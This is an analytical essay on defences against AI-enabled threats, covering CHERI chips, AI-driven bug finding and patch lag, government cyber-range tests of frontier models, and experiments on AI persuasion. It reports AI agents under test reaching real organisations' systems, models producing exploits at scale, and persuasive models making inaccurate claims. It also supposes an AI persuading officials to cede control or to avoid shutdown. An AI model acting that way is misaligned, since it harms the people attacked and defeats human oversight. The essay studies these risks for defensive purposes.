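CHERI is closest to the market in microcontrollers, the tiny processors inside appliances, sensors and industrial equipment. MSRC's *What's the smallest variety of CHERI?* (2022) explored how to fit CHERI into chips with tens to hundreds of kilobytes of memory, and Microsoft then designed a version for them called CHERIoT. CHERIoT reliably blocks use-after-free, which is harder on larger CHERI systems. The nonprofit lowRISC used the design in a development board called Sonata, and the British company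 SCI Semiconductor has announced a family of CHERIoT chips. The European firm Codasip has offered a larger CHERI processor design for other companies to license.

Adoption in phones, laptops and servers is much further off. In October 2026, Meignan--Masson and colleagues still described CHERI as available only on research hardware, which is true of the large processors they studied. They could not port the MySQL database to CHERI because they had no suitable version of OpenSSL.

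CHERI software is further along on FreeBSD than on Linux, which runs most servers. Developers have ported about 10,000 open-source packages to CheriBSD, according to the CHERI Alliance's *User space support*, but mostly for desktop use. The Alliance's *CHERI Roadmap for Linux* is still a plan to bring separate efforts together.

Manufacturers also want a common standard, so the same software can run on chips from different companies. RISC-V is an open instruction set that anyone may use to design a processor, and in 2025 a group at the organization that maintains it was still working on an official CHERI extension.

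Governments have paid for much of the work. DARPA supported the early prototypes, and Digital Security by Design, a five-year British program that began in 2019, funded Morello and Sonata. UKRI (2025), the British research funding agency, claims in its review of the program that CHERI would have blocked 70–100% of past memory errors, depending on the software. Public money has produced working prototypes but not yet a large market for them.

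### How long replacement would take

CHERI can't be added to an existing processor, so unlike safer software, it reaches owners only when they replace their devices. Suppose every new device has CHERI from some year onward, and owners replace phones after 4 years, laptops after 6, cars after 15 and factory controllers after 20. If the devices in use are evenly spread in age, all phones and laptops would have CHERI after 6 years, but only 40% of cars and 30% of controllers. These lifetimes are rough assumptions, and the 6 years start only when every manufacturer has switched, which would also take years.

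If superintelligence might be only six years away, as Buterin's critics feared, replacing industrial equipment on its normal schedule would leave most of it unprotected. Governments could require early replacement in a few critical places, such as power stations, waterworks and laboratories that can make pathogens, much as the FAA did with cockpit doors. Owners might also put a small CHERI device between an old machine and the network. That would protect the machine from some remote attacks, but not from an attacker who gets past the device or is already inside.

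### What CHERI leaves open

In the bank program from the discussion of proofs, Alice took money from Bob by sending him a negative amount. CHERI would not have stopped her, because the program used only memory it was allowed to use. It also would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, or someone who tricks an employee into approving a payment.

Such attacks are common. CHERIoT (2026) reviews a list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness. Use-after-free and out-of-bounds reads rank seventh and eighth, but the ninth and tenth are flaws that let attackers put their own commands or code into a program's input. Programmers have to prevent those two by designing the software differently.

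Side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing, are also outside CHERI's main purpose. In a discussion on Arm's forum titled *microarchitectural attacks*, one respondent calls any resistance Morello has to them "entirely coincidental". Physical interference can also defeat CHERI's checks. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) reports bypassing them in software simulations with one or two precisely placed hardware faults.

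### Inspecting chips for tampering

All of this assumes that the factory made the chip as designed. A manufacturer, or an AI in control of its machines, could add a hidden circuit that ignores the validity tag when it receives a secret signal. Ordinary tests would probably miss it because the chip would behave correctly until then.

An electron microscope can show a chip's fine detail, but preparing the chip means grinding it away. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues compared microscope images of four chips with design files that they had altered in 40 places. They detected 37 of the differences, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features. This is a good result, but it applies only to the chips they destroyed. A buyer could inspect a random sample from a batch, though this would probably miss tampering limited to a few chips.

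Buterin points to IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ), a method that the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang developed for checking a chip without destroying it. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a modified camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a suitably mounted chip. But this light has a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometers, and an ordinary microscope can't resolve details much smaller than half of that. Transistors in modern chips are far smaller, so IRIS could reveal a large extra block of circuitry but not a change to a few transistors.

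Buterin would therefore go further and design the manufacturing process for critical parts around inspection from the start. Such a process might use larger, slower transistors that inspectors can see. These transistors would be acceptable in a valve controller but not in a data center. Buterin adds that the same inspection techniques could help countries verify a treaty limiting AI hardware.

### Whether CHERI gives defenders the advantage

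CHERI removes most of one large class of attacks, but it does not by itself give defenders the advantage. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's bug-finding model, an attacker has a 94% chance of holding a usable bug if a program starts with ten and each side finds half. If CHERI makes six of the ten useless, roughly the kernel estimate with revocation, the chance falls to 68%. If it makes nine useless, as the X11 estimate suggests, the chance is 25%. That is a large gain, but far from the reliability needed against an irrecoverable failure. Attackers would also shift to the remaining bugs, as card thieves moved online when chips made cards hard to counterfeit.

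Compartments would improve these odds if an attacker needed several independent flaws to succeed. Engineers could also formally verify the code that controls the compartments, as they did with seL4, and use CHERI to contain the unverified code inside them.

This combination is most promising for a machine with one narrow job, such as a pump controller. Its software can be short enough to prove correct and its users need few privileges, so there are fewer logic errors to exploit and fewer people to deceive. Defenders could plausibly close most remote routes into such a machine. The combination is much less promising for a general-purpose laptop that runs millions of lines of changing code, even with a perfect CHERI processor.

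## Observation: AI attackers and defenders on existing software

Verified programs and CHERI chips will take years to replace the software and devices that people already own. Until then, attackers and defenders can both use AI to search that software for flaws, and each flaw they find helps whichever side acts on it first.

Buterin expects developers to catch bugs in new code before releasing it. Old code is harder to protect because it is already on people's machines. Someone has to find the flaw and write a fix, known as a patch, and then every owner has to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and one machine without the patch. Publishing a patch also helps attackers locate the flaw, so owners who are slow to install it can be in more danger than before.

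### How fast attackers and owners act

Time to exploit is the time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack that uses it. It is negative if the attack comes first. Time to patch is how long owners take to install a fix once they know a machine needs it.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of 2026. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which tracks such attacks. The distribution below comes from VulnCheck's full report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

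| Time from publication to first known attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1–2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2–4 years | 37 | 7% |
| Over 4 years | 55 | 11% |

The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the share of flaws that attackers had exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, so attackers did not get faster by every measure.

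Other companies report much shorter times. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean of −7 days for 2025, based on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant. The mean in 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time until CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists a flaw as exploited fell from 8.5 days to 5. These figures can't be combined because the companies count different flaws and measure to different end points, but all three sources show that the typical time has fallen.

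Organizations have been taking longer to patch their software, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which CyberScoop summarizes in *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. More than 13,000 organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

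In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) analyzes patching data that the security company Qualys supplied for the study. Each case is one flaw on CISA's list found on one system. Half of the cases that owners closed took 9 days or less from detection. But 35% of all cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, and 9% (about 47 million) had no prospect of closing soon. The 9-day and 43-day medians can both be right if organizations patch most of their machines quickly and the last few slowly.

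The last few unpatched machines matter because an attacker may need only one. Suppose an office has 20 machines with the same flaw, and each independently has a 9% chance of staying unpatched. The chance that at least one stays unpatched is 1 − 0.91^20, or about 85%.

Abbasi argues that owners are working as hard as ever but can't keep up, because the number of cases grew almost eightfold in four years. Qualys sells tools for automatic patching, so it benefits from this conclusion, though the backlog is real. The data also predate the sharp increase in patches caused by AI. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Owners don't need to treat all flaws as equally urgent, since only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026 had reached CISA's list, though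 a flaw joins that list only after someone has exploited it.

### What AI attackers can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

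A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the models could be due to chance. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

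AISI also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months (about 2.8-fold growth a year), and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (about 5.9-fold). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI can't measure by how much, because the models completed nearly all of its long tasks, the longest of which takes a human 12 hours. It also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

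The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI gives the model its initial access to the network. The results therefore show that a model can plan and carry out a long attack against a small, weakly defended network, but not that it could beat a competent security team. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who could cut off the intruder. The attack would then go unnoticed only 19% of the time, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 12%. A small business with nobody watching its network is much more like AISI's range than a bank is. AISI said in May that it was adding active defenses to its tests.

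AI has also made flaws in real software cheap to find. In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel. Hackaday reports that the model produced 948 working exploits, at roughly $1,300 each, that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to Linux's developers and submitting patches. An attacker with a similar model and a million dollars could presumably find many of the same flaws.

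Access to such models is spreading. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to run, so they can't later withdraw it from attackers. AISI found that the open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills, and in 2026 it measured a smaller gap. Keeping the best models private for a few months won't protect a vulnerable device for long if patching or replacing the device takes several years.

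OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under test had reached real organizations' systems, so ordinary defenses were not always enough.

Even so, criminals do not seem to have caused a matching increase in damage by mid-2026. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 published flaws whose discovery researchers credited to AI, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concluded that the danger had been overhyped. His evidence is limited because it covers only flaws that defenders found and made public, and attackers who find a flaw with AI have no reason to disclose it. Kutscher, whose firm investigates intrusions directly, also did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributed the vast majority to basic human and organizational failures.

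Only 32% of the intrusions in Kutscher's data began with an exploited software flaw. Others began with deceptive phone calls or with access that another criminal group had already gained, and patching alone would not have stopped many of those.

### Finding flaws has become easier than fixing them

Defenders can use the same skills. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a competition for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. These results suggest that writing a patch need not be slow or expensive, at least when the software's maintainers don't have to review it.

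Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let major software companies and other organizations use Mythos Preview to find software flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also searches open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

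Anthropic (2026) gives newer counts, for flaws of all severities, on its public dashboard:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

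Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may not know about every patch. Maintainers have released the 629 patches, but owners may not have installed them. The first number in the table is a poor measure of danger because it counts every distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

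Garrity doubts even the patch count. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual flaws, along with 1,654 duplicates. Nobody seems to have reconciled the two counts, but by either one, most of the reported flaws have no known patch.

Claude also overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 did not describe security flaws. Security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they counted any real bug as valid, even if the maintainer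 would not bother to fix it.

Someone has to read all of these reports, and CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of programs that accepted bug reports, including curl's, to backlogs. Anthropic has responded by promising in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them and getting patches installed.

Organizations with paid staff do much better with their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in one version of its Firefox browser. Customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

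Writing patches faster helps less if later steps stay slow. In mid-October 2026, Linux's developers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. Two weeks later, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many of the world's servers, still had not finished their fixes. If developers take 14 days to write a patch, a distributor takes 14 to package it, and an organization takes 43 to install it everywhere, the whole process takes 71 days. If AI writes the patch in a day, the process still takes 58.

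### Devices that may never get a patch

Some owners have nobody to install patches, or their devices are so old that the manufacturer no longer makes patches for them. Content management systems, the software behind many small websites, accounted for a third of the exploited flaws in Garrity's study. According to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026), attackers in one campaign targeted more than 1.4 million web domains through 27 flaws in add-ons for WordPress, the most popular content management system.

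Routers and other devices at the edge of a network are also frequent targets. They often can't run ordinary monitoring software, which makes attacks on them harder to interrupt too. Kutscher reports that one type of malware on such devices went undetected for nearly 400 days.

Industrial equipment worries people most because it controls physical processes such as power generation and water treatment. It often stays in service for decades, and an operator may have to stop production to update it. Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026) links to a report that attackers had exploited a flaw in converters that connect serial equipment, often older machines, to modern networks. Researchers had disclosed the flaw about two months earlier. The same page mentions a cyberattack on a California water utility, which said the intruders had not breached its industrial systems. The converter case shows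 how attackers can reach an old machine through a newer device, but two cases are too few to show how often such attacks succeed.

### Whether developers will catch up

iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin apuesta el 90% de su fortuna* (2026) summarizes Buterin's argument that AI makes constant checking cheap, which removes much of the attacker's old advantage of needing only one gap. In that account, the outcome depends on how much each organization spends on protecting itself.

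Some evidence supports his optimism. The developers of OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to computers remotely, have several times seen AI find a flaw that a different researcher then found independently. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws, a developer who searches first can fix many of the flaws an attacker would have found. But this overlap also makes slow patching more dangerous, since an attacker is more likely to know about the flaw too. After the OpenSSH team fixed a different flaw that autumn, attackers were exploiting it within about a week, and CISA gave US government agencies three days to patch it.

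The pessimistic reading is that small operators and old industrial systems will stay exposed for years, however good new software becomes. This seems likely without legal liability or some other pressure to repair or replace them. It is also compatible with Buterin's forecast, which mostly concerns code that developers have yet to release. Four observations would help to show how far each reading is right:

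- **Flaws in new releases.** If Buterin is right, the best AI tools should find fewer serious flaws in each new version of a program. Microsoft's monthly fixes fell from more than 1,400 in October 2026 to nearly 1,100 in November, but one month is not a trend, and the totals mix old code with new.
- **The age of exploited software.** About 30% of the flaws in Garrity's study had been public for more than a year before the first known attack. If that share rises while the total number of exploited flaws stays the same, attackers are probably moving to neglected systems.
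- **The unpatched remainder.** Automatic patching should shrink the 9% of cases that Abbasi found stuck open. If it stays at 9% while the number of flaws grows, more machines will be exposed even though developers are writing more patches.
- **Attacks on defended networks.** If models that succeed on AISI's current ranges usually fail against active defenders, organizations with good monitoring will have more time to patch.

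None of the patching figures separates power stations, waterworks and pathogen laboratories from ordinary offices. A few dozen unpatched control systems could do catastrophic harm, far more than a million hacked hobby websites would. Regulators could collect separate figures for critical sites, which would be a far better guide to the danger than a global average.

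## Persuasion experiments: whether people can be protected from manipulation by AI

An attacker who can't break into a computer can try to persuade its owner to give them access. Persuasion could also undermine a whole society's defenses. Buterin worries that an AI might convince a critical mass of people that they don't need to defend themselves, and that anyone who tries is a criminal.

### No specification for a fair argument

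Buterin separates info defense, his term for protection against manipulation, from cyber defense because people agree less about which arguments are illegitimate than about what makes software secure. For example, a programmer can prove that a bank's software never creates money because everyone agrees what that means.

Simple rules don't solve the problem. An AI forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by mentioning only the facts that favor one side. A ban on trying to change minds would stop a medical chatbot from urging a patient to finish her antibiotics. A rule that AIs must identify themselves is easy to check, but it doesn't limit what they argue.

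Narrower tactics are easier to define. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) lists five, including hollow flattery, favoring a brand and claiming human memories. Two of the researchers independently judged whether any of the tactics appeared in each of 150 chatbot messages, and they agreed on 91% of them. The chatbot had instructions to use one of the tactics in about a third of the messages. The definitions are precise enough for a warning tool, but they don't cover a one-sided case built from true facts, which seems to be how AI persuades best.

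### What makes AI persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. They measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group. Conversations moved opinion 41–52% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

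Telling the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective than facts. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, and training the model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6.

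Special training made small models much more persuasive. The team trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Restricting a few leading companies would therefore not stop others from using persuasive AI.

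### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The points in the table are relative to a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
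|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Practice against the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

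All the expert groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first four rows had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

The team also gave people a £1 bonus and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 7 pence. But giving away part of £1 is a very small sacrifice, so the result may not carry over to decisions that matter more.

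Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the team limited the AI to human speed and length, its effect dropped by 4.2 points and it tied with the coached debaters. The limited AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

This suggests a defense that the team did not test. A personal assistant could shorten a chatbot's replies and deliver them slowly, which might remove nearly a third of the effect. But the slower AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

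### Whether persuasion depends on falsehood

More persuasive AI was often less accurate in the 2025 experiments. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. The most likely explanation is that a model made to produce many claims gets more of them wrong.

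Fact-checking would therefore leave people better informed without making AI much less persuasive. People also can't do the checking unaided. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much participants thought the persuader had made things up.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. When the 2026 team contacted its participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The team also detected no remaining effect on donations when participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

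This is reassuring about a single conversation on politics, but much less so about decisions people can't take back, because someone persuaded for only an afternoon can still hand over a password or sign an order. People may also talk to the same AI every day, and neither study tested whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

However, the participants were paid volunteers, and many people would walk away from a long political conversation with a stranger. The experiments also didn't test anything close to persuading an official to give an AI control of weapons. They show that AI is better than experts at a kind of persuasion that works only moderately well.

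### Warnings and inoculation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning was that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Participants then talked with a model that tried to change their minds about housing or another political topic.

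The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37–60%). It did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning.

The 48% figure may overstate the warning's effect. The average reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and it is unclear which is closer to what people would experience. The paper has also not been peer reviewed. People in the study read the warning just before the conversation, and they might soon ignore one they saw every day. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labeling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

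Inoculation, also called prebunking, teaches people about manipulative tactics before they encounter them. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn these tactics by using them to spread fake stories. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which training against emotional manipulation helped people spot it, but didn't help them tell true from false information unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

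*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, 2021) found that the benefit of playing *Bad News* lasted at least three months when researchers tested players regularly, but largely disappeared within two months when they didn't. The regular tests probably acted as reminders, so a real program would need repeated boosters. Most of the evidence comes from headlines and posts rather than conversations with an AI that can answer objections.

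### Arguing people out of false beliefs

AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

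Evidence seems essential. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a follow-up in which the effect vanished when the AI tried to persuade people without counterevidence. For *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers asked 584 people who had become less convinced of a conspiracy theory what had persuaded them. Most mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own reasons, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People who had not changed their minds often complained of thin evidence or a biased AI.

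But according to the full title of the 2025 study, the dialogues "Build No Lasting Discernment Skills", so an AI that talks someone out of one false belief hasn't prepared them to recognize the next one.

Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Someone who believes that officials are hiding a plot may regard a chatbot that debunks it as the manipulator. A personal AI that did exactly as he wished might block the debunking to protect him. To do anything else, it would need a standard of good evidence that he might not accept.

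### Community Notes

Community Notes avoids having to define manipulation by showing only notes liked by users who typically disagree, as Baxter explains in *Community Notes* (2024). In simplified form, its algorithm predicts each user's rating of a note as:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm learns all these numbers from past ratings, and X publishes a note if its helpfulness score is high enough. Suppose 900 left-leaning users approve a note and 100 right-leaning users reject it. The note has 90% approval, but the viewpoint term explains most of that approval, so its helpfulness score stays low. A note that 70% of both groups approve would score much higher.

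The notes reduce sharing most when they appear early. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing happened before the note.

Coverage is another weakness. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, studied 283 misleading posts about the American election for which users had proposed accurate notes. On 74% of the posts, no note was visible to all users. That may be partly unavoidable, since a system that requires agreement across political camps will often show no note on the issues that divide them most.

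Community Notes also can't be used in private conversations. If an AI tells each of a million people something different, there is no single post for a crowd to correct.

### A less monolithic information system

Buterin's first remedy is a more fragmented internet with no dominant platform. No large trial has tested whether fragmentation protects people from AI. The argument for it is that it would stop one company from deciding what everybody sees. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI suppliers, who could gain power by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

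But a persuasive AI could join a thousand small communities at once, and few of them would have their own fact-checkers. Fragmentation would also weaken Community Notes, which needs people with opposing views on the same platform. Buterin favors both fragmentation and Community Notes, but they conflict unless the notes work across many sites, which he has suggested they could if browsers included them.

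### A personal AI guard

His second remedy is an AI that runs on a person's own device and is explicitly loyal to its owner. A superintelligent persuader would then face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf." His early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. Checking a rumor takes more judgment than checking an address against a list of known scams, which is fairly objective.

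AI Watchdog comes closest to a direct test. Its 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation, and the chatbot had ten opportunities to manipulate them. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. A separate AI checked the conversation for the five tactics, and in two of the groups a cartoon dog barked when that AI found one.

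People who received an alert they could dismiss followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the unprotected group. People whose alert required a written reply followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the unprotected group. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand didn't significantly reduce how often they followed the recommendations either.

A reduction of a quarter from a simple alert is promising, but each group had only about 30 people, and people might have followed some of the recommendations anyway. More importantly, the chatbot was not trying to evade the guard. It used five known tactics at fixed points, and the guard had definitions of all of them. A hostile AI could test its arguments against a copy of the guard and use only those that don't trigger an alert.

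People hardly noticed the manipulation even with help. About 80% of participants never flagged a message, though a button for doing so was always available. Flattery was the hardest to notice and the most effective. Participants flagged 4% of flattering messages and accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-fed delusions before those delusions appeared, and he was right that the defense came late. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention that OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that excessively validated harmful or delusional statements. As far as they know, their 2026 experiment was the first controlled test of defenses against this kind of manipulation in live conversations.

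### Whether the guard can be trusted

Abram Demski worries that AIs with similar training will have similar flaws. A guard that shares the attacker's flaws may miss the arguments it should catch. Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept their guard separate from the chatbot and used an openly available model, so that it need not share the chatbot company's incentives. That helps against a greedy company, but not against a flaw both models picked up from similar data.

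The guard must read what the attacker writes, so the attacker can try to manipulate it too. The guard's false alarms can also do harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that mistaken monitors can steer people away from accurate information.

Kokotajlo doubted that defenders would have any trustworthy AI, and this doubt applies to the guard too. He added that American leaders would not trust a Chinese analyzer. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative story that explains who builds the tools and when, and predicted that by the time anyone could build them, the hostile AI would already be working to stop them. Eli Lifland, who wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo and others, thought it mattered more whether people could learn by 2028 to tell a trustworthy AI from an untrustworthy one.

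Their objection is strongest against a guard that has to counter every argument a superintelligence makes. A guard can be useful for simpler jobs, such as slowing a conversation down, counting the claims its owner has not checked, or requiring a second opinion before a large payment. Existing models can do these things, so people could build and test such guards now.

### Protecting the people who decide

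If most people never adopt such tools, Buterin would fall back on protecting key decision makers, many of whom, he writes, are already comfortable consulting several AIs. A few thousand officials could get better tools and training than eight billion people could.

Expertise may not protect people much against persuasion by AI. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. None of the experiments tested senior officials, who have advisers and more to lose from a mistake, but an attacker would also put far more effort into persuading each of them than into persuading a random voter. Consulting several AIs helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

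### What can be hardened

Defenders can't prove that a person will resist every argument, but they can limit what one persuaded or deceived person can do. They can also make it much harder to lie about who is speaking.

| Target | How to harden it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Require a digital signature, or call back on a known number, before acting on a request | Persuading the real person to make the request |
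| Provenance | Have cameras and publishers sign their files so that later changes are detectable | Misleading people with genuine footage |
| Scams | Block known scam addresses and delay large payments to new recipients | Persuading a victim to ignore the warning and wait |
| Voting | Keep paper ballots and check a random sample by hand | Changing how people want to vote |

Signatures are secure only if nobody can break their cryptography, and provenance checks help only if people notice missing signatures. Both still have specifications that people can agree on and test. For the last column, warnings, notes and guards can only lower the odds of manipulation.

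Decision rules can increase the benefit of those lower odds. Suppose a committee of nine is deciding whether to give an AI control of a power grid, and each member independently has a 30% chance of voting yes. A majority approves about 10% of the time. If the AI's arguments raise each member's chance by 13 points, roughly the size of the attitude changes in the experiments, the committee approves 33% of the time. A guard that cut the increase to 10 points would lower this only to 27%. Requiring seven votes instead of five would lower it to 4%, even with the full 13-point increase.

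The calculation treats attitude points as probabilities of a yes vote, and it fails if all nine members rely on the same AI adviser. A high threshold also helps an AI that wants the committee to do nothing, as in a vote on shutting it down. The default therefore has to be the safe option. Buterin's proposed lock on AI chips works this way, so an AI that wanted to keep running would have to keep all three signatories persuaded.

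## Engineering assessments: threats where defense still trails

Buterin accepts that his biological defenses don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, but argues that neither could give an AI a "sudden clean victory" and that it is easier to see how people could defend against them with similar technology. Even if he is right about the speed, a slow disaster can be as irrecoverable as a sudden one. Ballistic missiles are a useful comparison because the United States has been trying to stop them for more than 65 years.

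### Life in mirror image

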